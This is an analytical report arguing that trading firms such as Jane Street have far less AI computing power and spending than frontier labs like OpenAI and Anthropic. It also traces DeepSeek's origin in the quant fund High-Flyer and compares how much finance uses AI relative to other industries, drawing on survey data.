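| Company | Date | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
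| Anthropic | December 2025 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | December 2025 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | December 2025 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Jane Street | May 2026 | at most about 250,000 | |
| XTX Markets | October 2026 | at most about 63,000 | |

Even on these generous assumptions, OpenAI had seven times as much computing power as Jane Street, and the smallest of the five labs had more than twice as much. The comparison also favours the trading firms by giving them between five and ten extra months to buy chips.

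XTX is probably well below its limit. Meta's cluster of 83,000 GB200 chips draws 150 megawatts (Lockwood, 2026, *Meta's GB200 cluster*), or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the Finnish building has enough power for at most about 12,500 such chips, because its storage also needs some. So many of XTX's 25,000 GPUs are either older models that use less electricity or are somewhere else.

Meta's cluster is also a good comparison for the Texas site because the racks probably have the same design. Meta's cluster has about twenty times as many GPUs.

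The labs use much of their computing power to answer customers' questions, while a trading firm can keep nearly all of its own for research and trading. OpenAI serves about a billion people, and Epoch AI estimates that only about half of its computing in 2025 went into research and training. But half of OpenAI's total is still about 870,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times Jane Street's limit.

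Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. Jane Street's limit falls between the two, at roughly what OpenAI had in the late summer of 2024. That was enough for OpenAI to produce some of the best models of the time, so Jane Street may well have enough chips to train a respectable language model, though only with the computing power a leading lab had nearly two years earlier.

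Jane Street's planned expansion could change this. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Rubin chip is about 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 at 8-bit calculations, which makes it equivalent to almost nine H100s. A hundred thousand Rubin chips would equal nearly 900,000 H100s, more than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. But the labs are buying new chips too. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. To catch up, Jane Street would have to increase its computing power faster than that for several years.

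### Spending

Jane Street's reported Crusoe contract averages $2.6 billion a year. If the CoreWeave contract also lasts five years, it adds $1.2 billion a year, bringing the total to $3.8 billion a year. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, about thirteen times that total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it spends $3.8 billion in about five weeks.

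Even if Jane Street used up the whole $6 billion CoreWeave contract in two years, its yearly total would rise only to $5.6 billion, about a ninth of OpenAI's. That total excludes whatever Jane Street spends on its own buildings and chips, for which there is no public figure.

OpenAI's 2025 figures provide a check. Its computing budget was about $17 billion, and its fleet averaged roughly a million H100-equivalents. At the same price, Jane Street's $3.8 billion a year would rent a little over 200,000. Jane Street will probably get more than that because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but it would need several times as much to match even Anthropic's 2025 fleet.

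The gap in future commitments is even wider. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is 47 times the combined $19 billion of Jane Street's two contracts.

Comparing contracts with a single supplier can understate the gap in computing power between Jane Street and the AI labs. The Next Web's *Jane Street commits $6 billion to CoreWeave* (2026) compares Jane Street's contract with one of about $12 billion for OpenAI, which makes the trading firm look half as big. But two later extensions had raised OpenAI's total at CoreWeave to about $22.4 billion by September 2025, and OpenAI also rents from Microsoft, Oracle and others. Meta's contracts with CoreWeave come to $35 billion, and Meta also has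 enormous data centres of its own.

Trading firms have one financial advantage in that they can pay for chips out of profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because it had to rent expensive computing at short notice. But investors will fund an AI lab far beyond its current income, and at the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Even if Jane Street had put its entire 2025 trading revenue of $39.6 billion into computing, it would have spent less than OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

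Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the large cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026, about two hundred times Jane Street's yearly contracts. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

The five labs in the table account for about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of more than 15 million, so well over half belongs to other users, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* also concludes. Some of the remainder could belong to financial firms, but Google's and Meta's own products, other cloud customers and Chinese companies are much more likely users. A trading firm that secretly rented a million H100-equivalents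 would have paid around $17 billion a year at OpenAI's 2025 prices, which few financial firms of any kind could afford.

### Training a very large model in Texas

Suppose Jane Street used its entire Texas site to train a single model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount at which some AI laws begin to apply.

The first step is to find the speed of the chips, and NVIDIA's advertised figures are too high for this purpose. M Computers' slides, *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025), give 72 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for a machine with eight Blackwell Ultra chips, or 9 × 10¹⁵ per chip. That figure is for 8-bit arithmetic and includes a shortcut that works only if half the numbers in the calculation are zeros. The speed falls to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ without the shortcut, and halves again to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ with the more precise 16-bit numbers that developers have traditionally used for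 training. The liquid-cooled NVL72 racks run the chips slightly faster, at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

Because of the time chips spend waiting, developers typically get only about 40% of the theoretical speed in large training runs for language models. So the site as a whole would manage

4,032 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

and the run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4.0 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

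This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the time falls to about 145 days. With 20% utilisation, which is plausible for the data-heavy models that trading firms train, it rises to nearly 19 months. The same number of Rubin chips would need about 180 days with 16-bit arithmetic, or 41 days with 8-bit, if SemiAnalysis is right about their speed.

A smaller training run would be more practical. OpenAI probably used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and the Texas site could do that much computation in about two months.

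OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 hours. A hundred thousand Blackwell chips, just above the most Jane Street can have had in May 2026, would need about 12 days. Neither company would use its whole fleet in this way.

The final training run also accounts for only part of the computing needed to develop a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments, and found the same pattern at other labs. If experiments took as much computation as the final run, the Texas site would need about 19 months for both, and the labs would have newer models by the time this one was ready.

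Jane Street seems to have no such plan. According to songkwwwwwww's summary, the CoreWeave contract is meant to let researchers try many designs quickly, and the firm always has more experiments waiting than it has computing power to run. If it spent 290 days on one model, it would have to give up almost all the work it built the site to do.

### Drug companies and carmakers

Finance looks much stronger when compared with other industries outside technology. In October 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly announced a computer with just over 1,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which it and NVIDIA described as the most powerful owned by any drug company. That is about 2,300 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the computing power at Jane Street's Texas site alone. Trading firms had already signed contracts worth billions with cloud companies when Channel Insider listed pharmaceutical companies among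 the customers those companies might still win.

Carmakers are closer to the trading firms in computing power. Tesla told shareholders in July 2025 that its main cluster in Texas had reached the equivalent of 67,000 H100s, slightly more than XTX can plausibly have. Tesla uses the cluster to train the software that drives its cars. Hyundai announced in October 2025 that it would build a system with 50,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. Jane Street may have more than either carmaker, but the description "tens of thousands of GPUs" is too vague to tell.

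These figures for other industries are more than a year old, and drug companies also rent computing that isn't included in such announcements. Still, a drug company would need a very large unannounced contract to have caught up with Jane Street.

Trading firms buy so many chips because they can use a better forecast the next day and, if it makes money, spend the profit on more chips. A drug company with a better model still has to test its drugs on people, which takes years.

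### Researchers and their pay

According to songkwwwwwww, people at Jane Street see the growth from tens of thousands of GPUs to hundreds of thousands as a matter of money and logistics. They find it harder to hire exceptional people and to have enough experienced staff to train them. The firm has more than 3,500 employees, but many trade, write ordinary software or run the business. It is looking for chip designers and for researchers who have designed neural networks or worked on pre-training language models.

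Hedgeweek, citing a Bloomberg report, says trading firms offer people who have just finished a PhD in machine learning first-year pay packages of $450,000 to $650,000, with some reaching $800,000. These are estimates from recruiters, who have an incentive to estimate high because firms commonly pay them a percentage of the new hire's salary.

The AI labs compete for staff by offering public recognition and company shares. An AI lab's products are famous and some of its work is published, while a researcher at a trading firm may never be able to tell anyone what they discovered. The shares can be worth a great deal. According to Nolan, Anthropic's costs for the third quarter of 2026 included $2 billion for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations. With that money, a trading firm could pay about 3,000 new PhDs $650,000 each for a year.

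Staff move in both directions between financial firms and AI labs. Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI, and researchers have left the quant fund Two Sigma for Anthropic. Former Google DeepMind scientists have gone to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. Hedgeweek's reports give no totals, so we can't tell from them which side is gaining. But finance probably hasn't quietly hired most of the best researchers, because if it had, we'd expect to hear of very few people leaving for the labs.

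Staff who change employers also spread knowledge. Someone who leaves DeepMind can't take its code, but their memory of which ideas failed can save a new employer months of work.

Trading firms also pay for academic research. Qube Research & Technologies, a London quant fund, sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. G-Research, another London firm, has funded 36 researchers through a European network of AI laboratories and supports 43 PhD students at eight British universities. Jump Trading has also expanded its university partnerships.

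That adds up to about 150 people, if none of them appears twice. At an assumed $60,000 each, they cost around $9 million a year, less than Jane Street's two computing contracts cost per day. The money probably matters more for recruitment than for research. A firm that sponsors a student gets to know them years before they look for a job, and can make an offer before an AI lab does.

### The sector as a whole

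Finance as a whole also appears to have less computing power than OpenAI alone. For a rough upper limit, suppose Jane Street has the most GPUs it can have, just under 100,000, and Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities each have as many. Add 25,000 for XTX, 10,000 each for Jump and Susquehanna, and 2,000 for Quadrature. If all of these are Blackwells, the total is just under 900,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Tower Research, DRW and the banks would add something, but they would need about as much again for finance to match OpenAI, and more than five times as much for it to match the five labs together.

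These firms are also rivals, and none can train a model on another's chips. Finance is well behind the AI labs in resources, and Tabarrok is wrong to say that finance's AIs have the most compute. Trading firms are among the best-equipped companies outside the technology industry, and they can hire the same people as the labs, though probably not more of them.

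## Financial firms that build or buy general-purpose models

Anyone who thinks finance might lead in general-purpose AI will probably cite DeepSeek first. The founder of the Chinese quant fund High-Flyer used the fund's chips to start DeepSeek, and people all over the world now use its models. Jane Street has far more chips than High-Flyer had, probably enough to train a respectable language model, but it seems to have no plan to train one.

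### From High-Flyer to DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng studied AI at Zhejiang University and founded High-Flyer in 2015. By 2021, the fund managed more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion). *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), a translated interview, reports that Liang had bought 100 GPUs by 2015, 1,000 by 2019 and about 10,000 by 2021. The fund's first large cluster, Firefly I, cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 GPUs. Its successor cost a billion yuan and had about 10,000 A100s, then NVIDIA's best chip.

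Liang told 于 that "just a few cards would be enough" for investing alone, and that he bought the rest of High-Flyer's chips mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He was recruiting researchers at the time, so he had a reason to stress curiosity over profit. His claim sounds odd because Jane Street has tens of thousands of GPUs, but it is more plausible in mainland China, where investors can't sell shares on the day they buy them. That rule removes much of the use for models that forecast the next few seconds.

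The engineers also saved money. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper on the second cluster, describes how they connected cheaper versions of the A100 with a custom network and custom software. The cluster had 80% of the performance of NVIDIA's own A100 system, at about half the construction cost and less than 60% of the power.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of such chips to China. High-Flyer already had its 10,000, which Fortune (2025) calls critical to what followed. At most five companies in China had that many, according to a Chinese report that 于 cites. By Epoch AI's measure, though, 10,000 A100s equal only about 3,200 H100s, roughly a third of the computing power at Jane Street's Texas site.

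High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large models, and set up DeepSeek as a separate company that summer. Liang explained to 于 that the models had no direct connection with finance. Some High-Flyer staff moved to DeepSeek temporarily. The fund paid for the research because venture capitalists wanted a product, and a way to sell their shares, sooner than Liang did. The fund had recently apologised to its investors for heavy losses, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek*.

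DeepSeek (2026) dates its V3 model to December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights, but it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights (37 billion here) for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA had modified to satisfy the export rules. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, so the total was

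6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the speed estimated earlier for Jane Street's Texas site, DeepSeek's final training run would take less than ten days. The run cost DeepSeek about $5.6 million at market rental rates, excluding salaries and all earlier experiments.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason at length before answering. R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several tests, and American technology shares fell sharply. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone with enough GPUs can run them.

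The lab has since outgrown the fund. DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) in its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng quietly raises another 50 billion as several of his quant funds turn negative for the year"). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, while the internet company Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. Liang kept control by leading the round, as Jiang explained in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

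High-Flyer could not have paid for this, as a rough calculation shows. It manages over 70 billion yuan and returned an average of about 57% in 2025. If it had managed that much all year and kept a fifth of the profit, as hedge funds commonly do, it would have earned about 8 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what DeepSeek raised. That estimate is also for a very good year. In July 2026, all nine High-Flyer funds that published results lost more than 20%. By August, DeepSeek was planning to raise another 50 billion yuan.

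### DeepSeek against the leading models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the most thorough outside test of a recent DeepSeek model. It tested V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had previewed in April, on nine benchmarks and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). Five of the nine benchmarks show this lag.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
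|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro is close to the others in mathematics and science, where the questions are public. It is far behind on the puzzles and on PortBench. CAISI and the puzzles' makers keep those tasks private, so a developer can't easily train for them.

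CAISI combines the results with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's probability of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The fitted abilities are then put on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

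CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. DeepSeek also largely concedes the gap. In a technical paper quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, it puts V4 roughly three to six months behind the best models. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, and never by less than four.

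In September DeepSeek (2026) released its next model, V4.1-Flash, which outperformed V4 Pro with about a third as many weights, and began to phase out V4 Pro. V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on the benchmark LiveBench, compared with 83.4 for the best Anthropic model, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) ("DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash narrows the gap between top Chinese and US models to 3%"). The 3% in the headline is an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15% early in the year.

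That probably overstates how close DeepSeek is, because LiveBench scores are near the maximum. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's. Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026) reports that early outside tests found the model outstanding for its price but not clearly ahead in ability.

DeepSeek isn't clearly the best lab in China. Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, none of which came out of a fund, have all outscored its V4 Pro model on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten evaluations. In a version of the index reported by the newsletter The Code, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. The best Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 44, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 40 and V4 Pro scored 36. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is not among those scores and has presumably narrowed the gap. In October, Moonshot again came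 nearest the top, three points behind the leading American model, while DeepSeek came second in a cybersecurity ranking, according to 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* ("Chinese AI close on America's heels").

The gap may widen again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), Ahmed warned in late November that it could reach nine months. Export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy, and American companies are trying to stop those labs from training on the outputs of American models.

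### Other Chinese funds

Ubiquant, or Jiukun in Chinese, is another large quant fund, with about $7.5 billion under management in 2024. Its AI group, IQuest Lab, released the IQuest-Coder-V1 family of programming models around the start of 2026. The largest has 40 billion weights. IQuest initially reported that this model solved 81.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. That score would have put it ahead of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 77.2%.

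A flaw in the test setup left later versions of the software, which contained the fixes, where the model could find them. IQuest corrected the score to 76.2%, still impressive for a model of that size. The mistake is awkward for a quant fund because trading researchers try to keep later information from leaking into their historical data in the same way.

Ubiquant's researchers also published the Universal Reasoning Model, a small network that solved 53.8% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 16% of those in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. It solves puzzles but can't use language. So Ubiquant has shown skill in two areas but hasn't produced a competitor to DeepSeek's general models.

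Most Chinese funds haven't tried to build general-purpose models. According to OODA Loop's *After DeepSeek, Chinese fund managers beat High-Flyer’s path to AI*, Baiont, Wizard Quant and Mingshi are expanding their AI research, but most such funds use AI to find trading signals. Dozens of mutual fund companies are adding DeepSeek's models to their work rather than building their own.

### BloombergGPT

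In March 2023 the data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch for finance. Bloomberg assembled about 363 billion tokens of financial text, such as news, company filings and press releases from its archives, and 345 billion tokens of general text. Training took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 GPUs. BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than the other models of similar size that Bloomberg tested.

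OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues, some of them researchers at JPMorgan, tested it in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* One task was to answer a chain of questions about a company's report, which requires finding the right figures and doing arithmetic with them. GPT-4 got 76% right and the cheaper ChatGPT 60%, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 also beat BloombergGPT at judging whether a sentence of financial news was positive or negative, with an F1 score of 0.86 against 0.51. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial contracts.

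The comparison shows that a firm with excellent data and a few hundred GPUs could not keep up with a lab that used far more computation. OpenAI probably used more than eighty times as much for GPT-4 as Bloomberg did for its model. The firm also could not expect to stay level by training a bigger model once, because the labs release a better one every few months. The comparison can't show that specialised training data is useless, because the gap in computation was so large and because GPT-4 may have seen some of the test questions, which were public.

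A specialised model can still do better on a narrow task. In *Greenback Bears and Fiscal Hawks* (2024), Anderson and colleagues at the hedge fund Balyasny describe an embedding model, which turns each passage of text into a list of numbers so that a program can find the passages closest to a question. They trained it on 14.3 million pairs of financial questions and passages. On Balyasny's own test, it ranked the right passage first 62.8% of the time, compared with 39.2% for OpenAI's best embedding model. A general-purpose model can then read the passage and write the answer, so the fund benefits from its own data without the expense of building a general-purpose model itself.

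### Renting the expensive part

JPMorgan had a technology budget of about $18 billion in 2025, roughly what OpenAI spent on computing that year. Most of that budget keeps payments, trading systems and branches running, but JPMorgan could afford its own large language model if any bank could. It chose instead to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which staff reach through LLM Suite, a portal the bank introduced in 2024. By 2025 more than 200,000 employees had access. The bank's own engineers connected the models to its data and controlled what staff could do with them.

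Balyasny also relies on the labs for its general-purpose models. It seems to have been the only financial firm Anthropic named among the selected customers that tested Claude Opus 4.7 before its release, according to eFinancialCareers' *Jane Street's AI jobs have more going for them than $300k salaries*.

Firms that don't want to send confidential data to an outside supplier can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. One such model, V4.1-Flash, is licensed for commercial use. It has 552 billion weights, so a single server with eight Blackwell GPUs could hold it if each weight were stored in one byte.

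Renting the same model costs so little that a fund would need a very good reason to train its own for work such as summarizing annual reports. Franzen gives DeepSeek's off-peak prices as $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 per million tokens of output. At those prices, a fund would pay $150 to process 10,000 reports of 100,000 tokens each, and $6 to generate a 1,000-token summary of each one.

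In Hedgeweek's *The blurring lines between hedge funds and AI labs*, Richard Craib, who founded the AI-based hedge fund Numerai, argues that a language model can do everything between a quant fund's data and its returns. Every fund can rent the same model from Anthropic, so he thinks the advantage comes from "almost becoming an AI lab yourself." Joe O'Donnell, who runs the AI supplier Canary Data, replies that very few funds could build a model good enough to improve their results. Both men stand to gain if investors agree with them, because Numerai runs its own language models and Canary Data sells AI tools to investors who don't have their own models.

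The hedge fund Millennium is reportedly planning an AI lab that is likely to cost about $100 million a year. OpenAI plans to spend that much on computing every 18 hours, on average, in 2026. If Millennium spent half the money on chips, at the prices OpenAI paid in 2025, it could rent about 3,000 H100s for the year. That is more chips than DeepSeek used for V3's final training run, so Millennium could probably train a model of that quality. But it can download V3, and much better models, for free. The money would be better spent on adapting open models to Millennium's own data and building tools around them. That seems close to the lab's reported aim, which is to develop and apply the technology Millennium already has.

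Marketing may also explain some of the interest in labs. Hedgeweek found that investors now routinely examine a fund's use of AI before investing. A fund that can show them a lab may attract more money even if the lab does not improve its trading.

### Shares in AI labs

A financial firm can also buy part of an AI lab. By June 2026, the Anthropic shares that Jane Street had bought from FTX were worth about $5 billion, less than the $6 billion the firm has committed to CoreWeave for computing. Anthropic also listed Jane Street among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. The venture arm of the quant fund D. E. Shaw co-led another Anthropic round in February 2026.

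These investors don't get Anthropic's model weights, and the FTX shares came without voting rights. They don't seem to get better service either. Balyasny was listed as an early tester of Opus 4.7, but Jane Street, which holds billions of dollars in Anthropic shares, was not. eFinancialCareers guesses that Jane Street knew about the model anyway, which is plausible, but any large customer might have known too.

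Jane Street's stake in Anthropic hedges its bet on its own AI. If general-purpose models turn out to trade better than the firm's specialised ones, Jane Street loses some of its advantage, but its Anthropic shares will probably rise in value. A firm that expected to overtake the AI labs would have less reason to own shares in one.

### What DeepSeek's origin is evidence for

DeepSeek shows that a quant fund can start a serious AI lab. High-Flyer supplied the money, the chips and some of the people, and its engineers' experience building a cheap cluster was directly useful. American trading firms have more of almost all of these resources. Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025 was more than thirty times the generous estimate above of High-Flyer's fees that year, so it could pay for a lab of DeepSeek's size without outside investors.

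DeepSeek is much weaker evidence that finance is ahead. It got its general ability by training on text and code, and Liang separated the company from the fund because the work had so little to do with trading. V3 would have been just as good even if High-Flyer's price forecasts had been mediocre.

High-Flyer also benefited from lucky timing. It bought its A100s before the export controls, almost nobody else in China had so many, and it began its project when 10,000 were enough. An American trading firm has no such advantage over OpenAI or Google, which have several times as many chips.

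DeepSeek is also the best-known case. There are hundreds of quant funds, and the others that have published general-purpose models have been much less successful. If trading experience gave a firm a real head start in building language models, we would expect several funds to be near the top of the rankings by now, and DeepSeek to be ahead of Moonshot and Zhipu, which started without a fund's help.

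## Whether finance uses AI more than other industries

Finance probably isn't the heaviest user of AI. Where surveys allow a comparison, AI use is most common in the information industry (software, telecoms, publishing and media), and finance is roughly level with professional services, which include law, accounting, consulting and engineering. Even heavy use wouldn't mean that finance develops much AI, because most banks and funds rent or download general-purpose models instead of building them.

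### American firms and workers

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey. Every two weeks, it asks each of 200,000 businesses, from a sample of about 1.2 million, whether it used AI "in any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that by early May, 39.7% of businesses in information and 33.9% in finance and insurance said yes, compared with 19.8% of all businesses and around 14% in retail.

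Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, averaged the last four surveys of 2025 and found professional services slightly ahead of finance, at 33% against 30%. CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* gives Census figures that seem to be from later in 2026. Professional services are again ahead of finance, at 37.6% against 36.0%, and information is higher than both, at 43.7%.

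*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 survey responses from the winter of 2025–26 and reports that only about one business in ten answers the survey. That response rate is low, but most of the questions cover topics such as revenue, prices and staffing, so enthusiasm for AI probably has little effect on who replies.

Among very large firms, size matters more than industry. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50% to 60% of very large firms use AI in each of the three industries. A very large bank is therefore more likely to use AI than a typical information business.

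Surveys of workers give much higher figures. The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses each quarter to its questions about generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). Allen reports that in November 2025, 63% of finance workers said they used generative AI for their job, compared with 70% in information, 62% in professional services and 41% of all workers.

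The ranking of those three industries is uncertain. Finance and insurance employ about 4% of American workers, so perhaps 200 of them answered the survey. With a random sample of 200, a result of 63% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The one-point lead over professional services is too small to be meaningful, and even the gap with information could be due to chance.

Most of these workers use AI for only a small part of the week. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, estimate that finance and insurance workers actively used generative AI for 9.7% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly four hours of a 40-hour week. The estimate was 9.6% in late 2024. Between those dates it halved in a single quarter and then recovered, probably because the sample is small. So there is no clear evidence that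 this share has grown.

The data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) shows that the share of people in "business and financial operations" using generative AI for work rose from 41.8% to 60.3% in a year. This category is a group of occupations, though people sometimes mistake it for the finance industry. It includes an accountant at a car company but excludes a bank teller.

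### European surveys

The official European figures can't show whether finance uses AI more than other industries because they leave finance out. The EU's survey of businesses has not covered banks or insurers since 2014. Its 2025 sample included 157,000 businesses with at least ten workers, according to Eurostat (2025), the EU's statistics office. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that more than 60% of information and communication businesses used at least one AI technology, as did 40% of professional and scientific ones, compared with an average of 20% across all the industries in the survey.

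Those figures are already old. In Germany the share of businesses using AI rose from 26% to 37% between 2025 and 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) ("More than one in three companies uses artificial intelligence in 2026"). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 points in a year. It also reports that 96% of businesses in publishing, content production and computing services use AI, so no financial sector can be far ahead of that group.

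Britain's main business survey also leaves out finance. In it, ONS, the national statistics office, found that 35% of businesses with at least ten workers used AI in June 2026, as did 58% of those in information and communication. ONS's *FOI reference* (2026), a published reply to someone who asked how many banks and fund managers used AI, says the office has no such figures because the survey's sample doesn't include finance or insurance.

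The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites two other British figures for finance, which are very far apart. The first is 21% for finance and real estate combined, against 16% for the whole economy. It comes from *AI Adoption Research*, a survey for the government's technology department (DSIT) that used 3,500 telephone interviews with businesses of all kinds in early 2025. The second is 75%, found in 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct.

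| Source | Share of | Date | Finance | Information | Professional services | All in survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | US firms | End of 2025 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 18% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | US firms | May 2026 | 33.9% | 39.7% | – | 19.8% |
| Allen | US workers | November 2025 | 63% | 70% | 62% | 41% |
| data.europa.eu | EU firms | 2025 | Not covered | Over 60% | 40% | 20% |
| ONS | UK firms | June 2026 | Not covered | 58% | – | 35% |
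| DSIT | UK firms | Early 2025 | 21%, with real estate | – | – | 16% |
| Bank of England | UK financial firms | 2024 | 75% | – | – | – |

Only figures in the same row can be safely compared. The Bank of England's 75% and the 58% for British information businesses, for example, come from surveys that differ in almost everything except the country, so the gap between them doesn't show that finance leads.

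### Why the figures disagree

The two British surveys of finance differ mainly in which firms answered. Finextra reports that the Bank of England's sample had 118 firms, and the government's plan attributes their high rate of AI use to their size. The other, a telephone survey, mostly reached small businesses, since most businesses are small, and it grouped estate agents with banks.

The adoption rate also depends on whether one counts firms or jobs. If 99 small brokers with ten employees each don't use AI and one bank with 10,000 employees does, only 1% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the employees work at a firm that uses it. This explains much of the gap between two figures Allen reports: 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had. The second figure comes from a Federal Reserve survey of about 1,000 executives.

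A high adoption figure can also include very light use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The executives' own use averaged only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Only 10% of British businesses that use AI told the ONS that they use it extensively.

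The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services". Allen's growth rates for that question imply that about 17% of financial firms said yes in September 2025. Around 30% said yes at the end of the year, after the bureau had broadened the question. Some firms may have started using AI in those three months, but most of the increase must come from firms that were already using it for work such as marketing or internal reports. Professional services went from about 23% to 33%, so their lead over finance was larger under the older question.

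The survey question changed again in October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes an executive order that made federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name has had little visible effect so far. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share of all businesses using AI at 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 25.0% in the second survey after it. The question's new examples may matter more for finance, because they include "forecasting or pricing", and insurers and trading firms have used statistical models to do both for decades.

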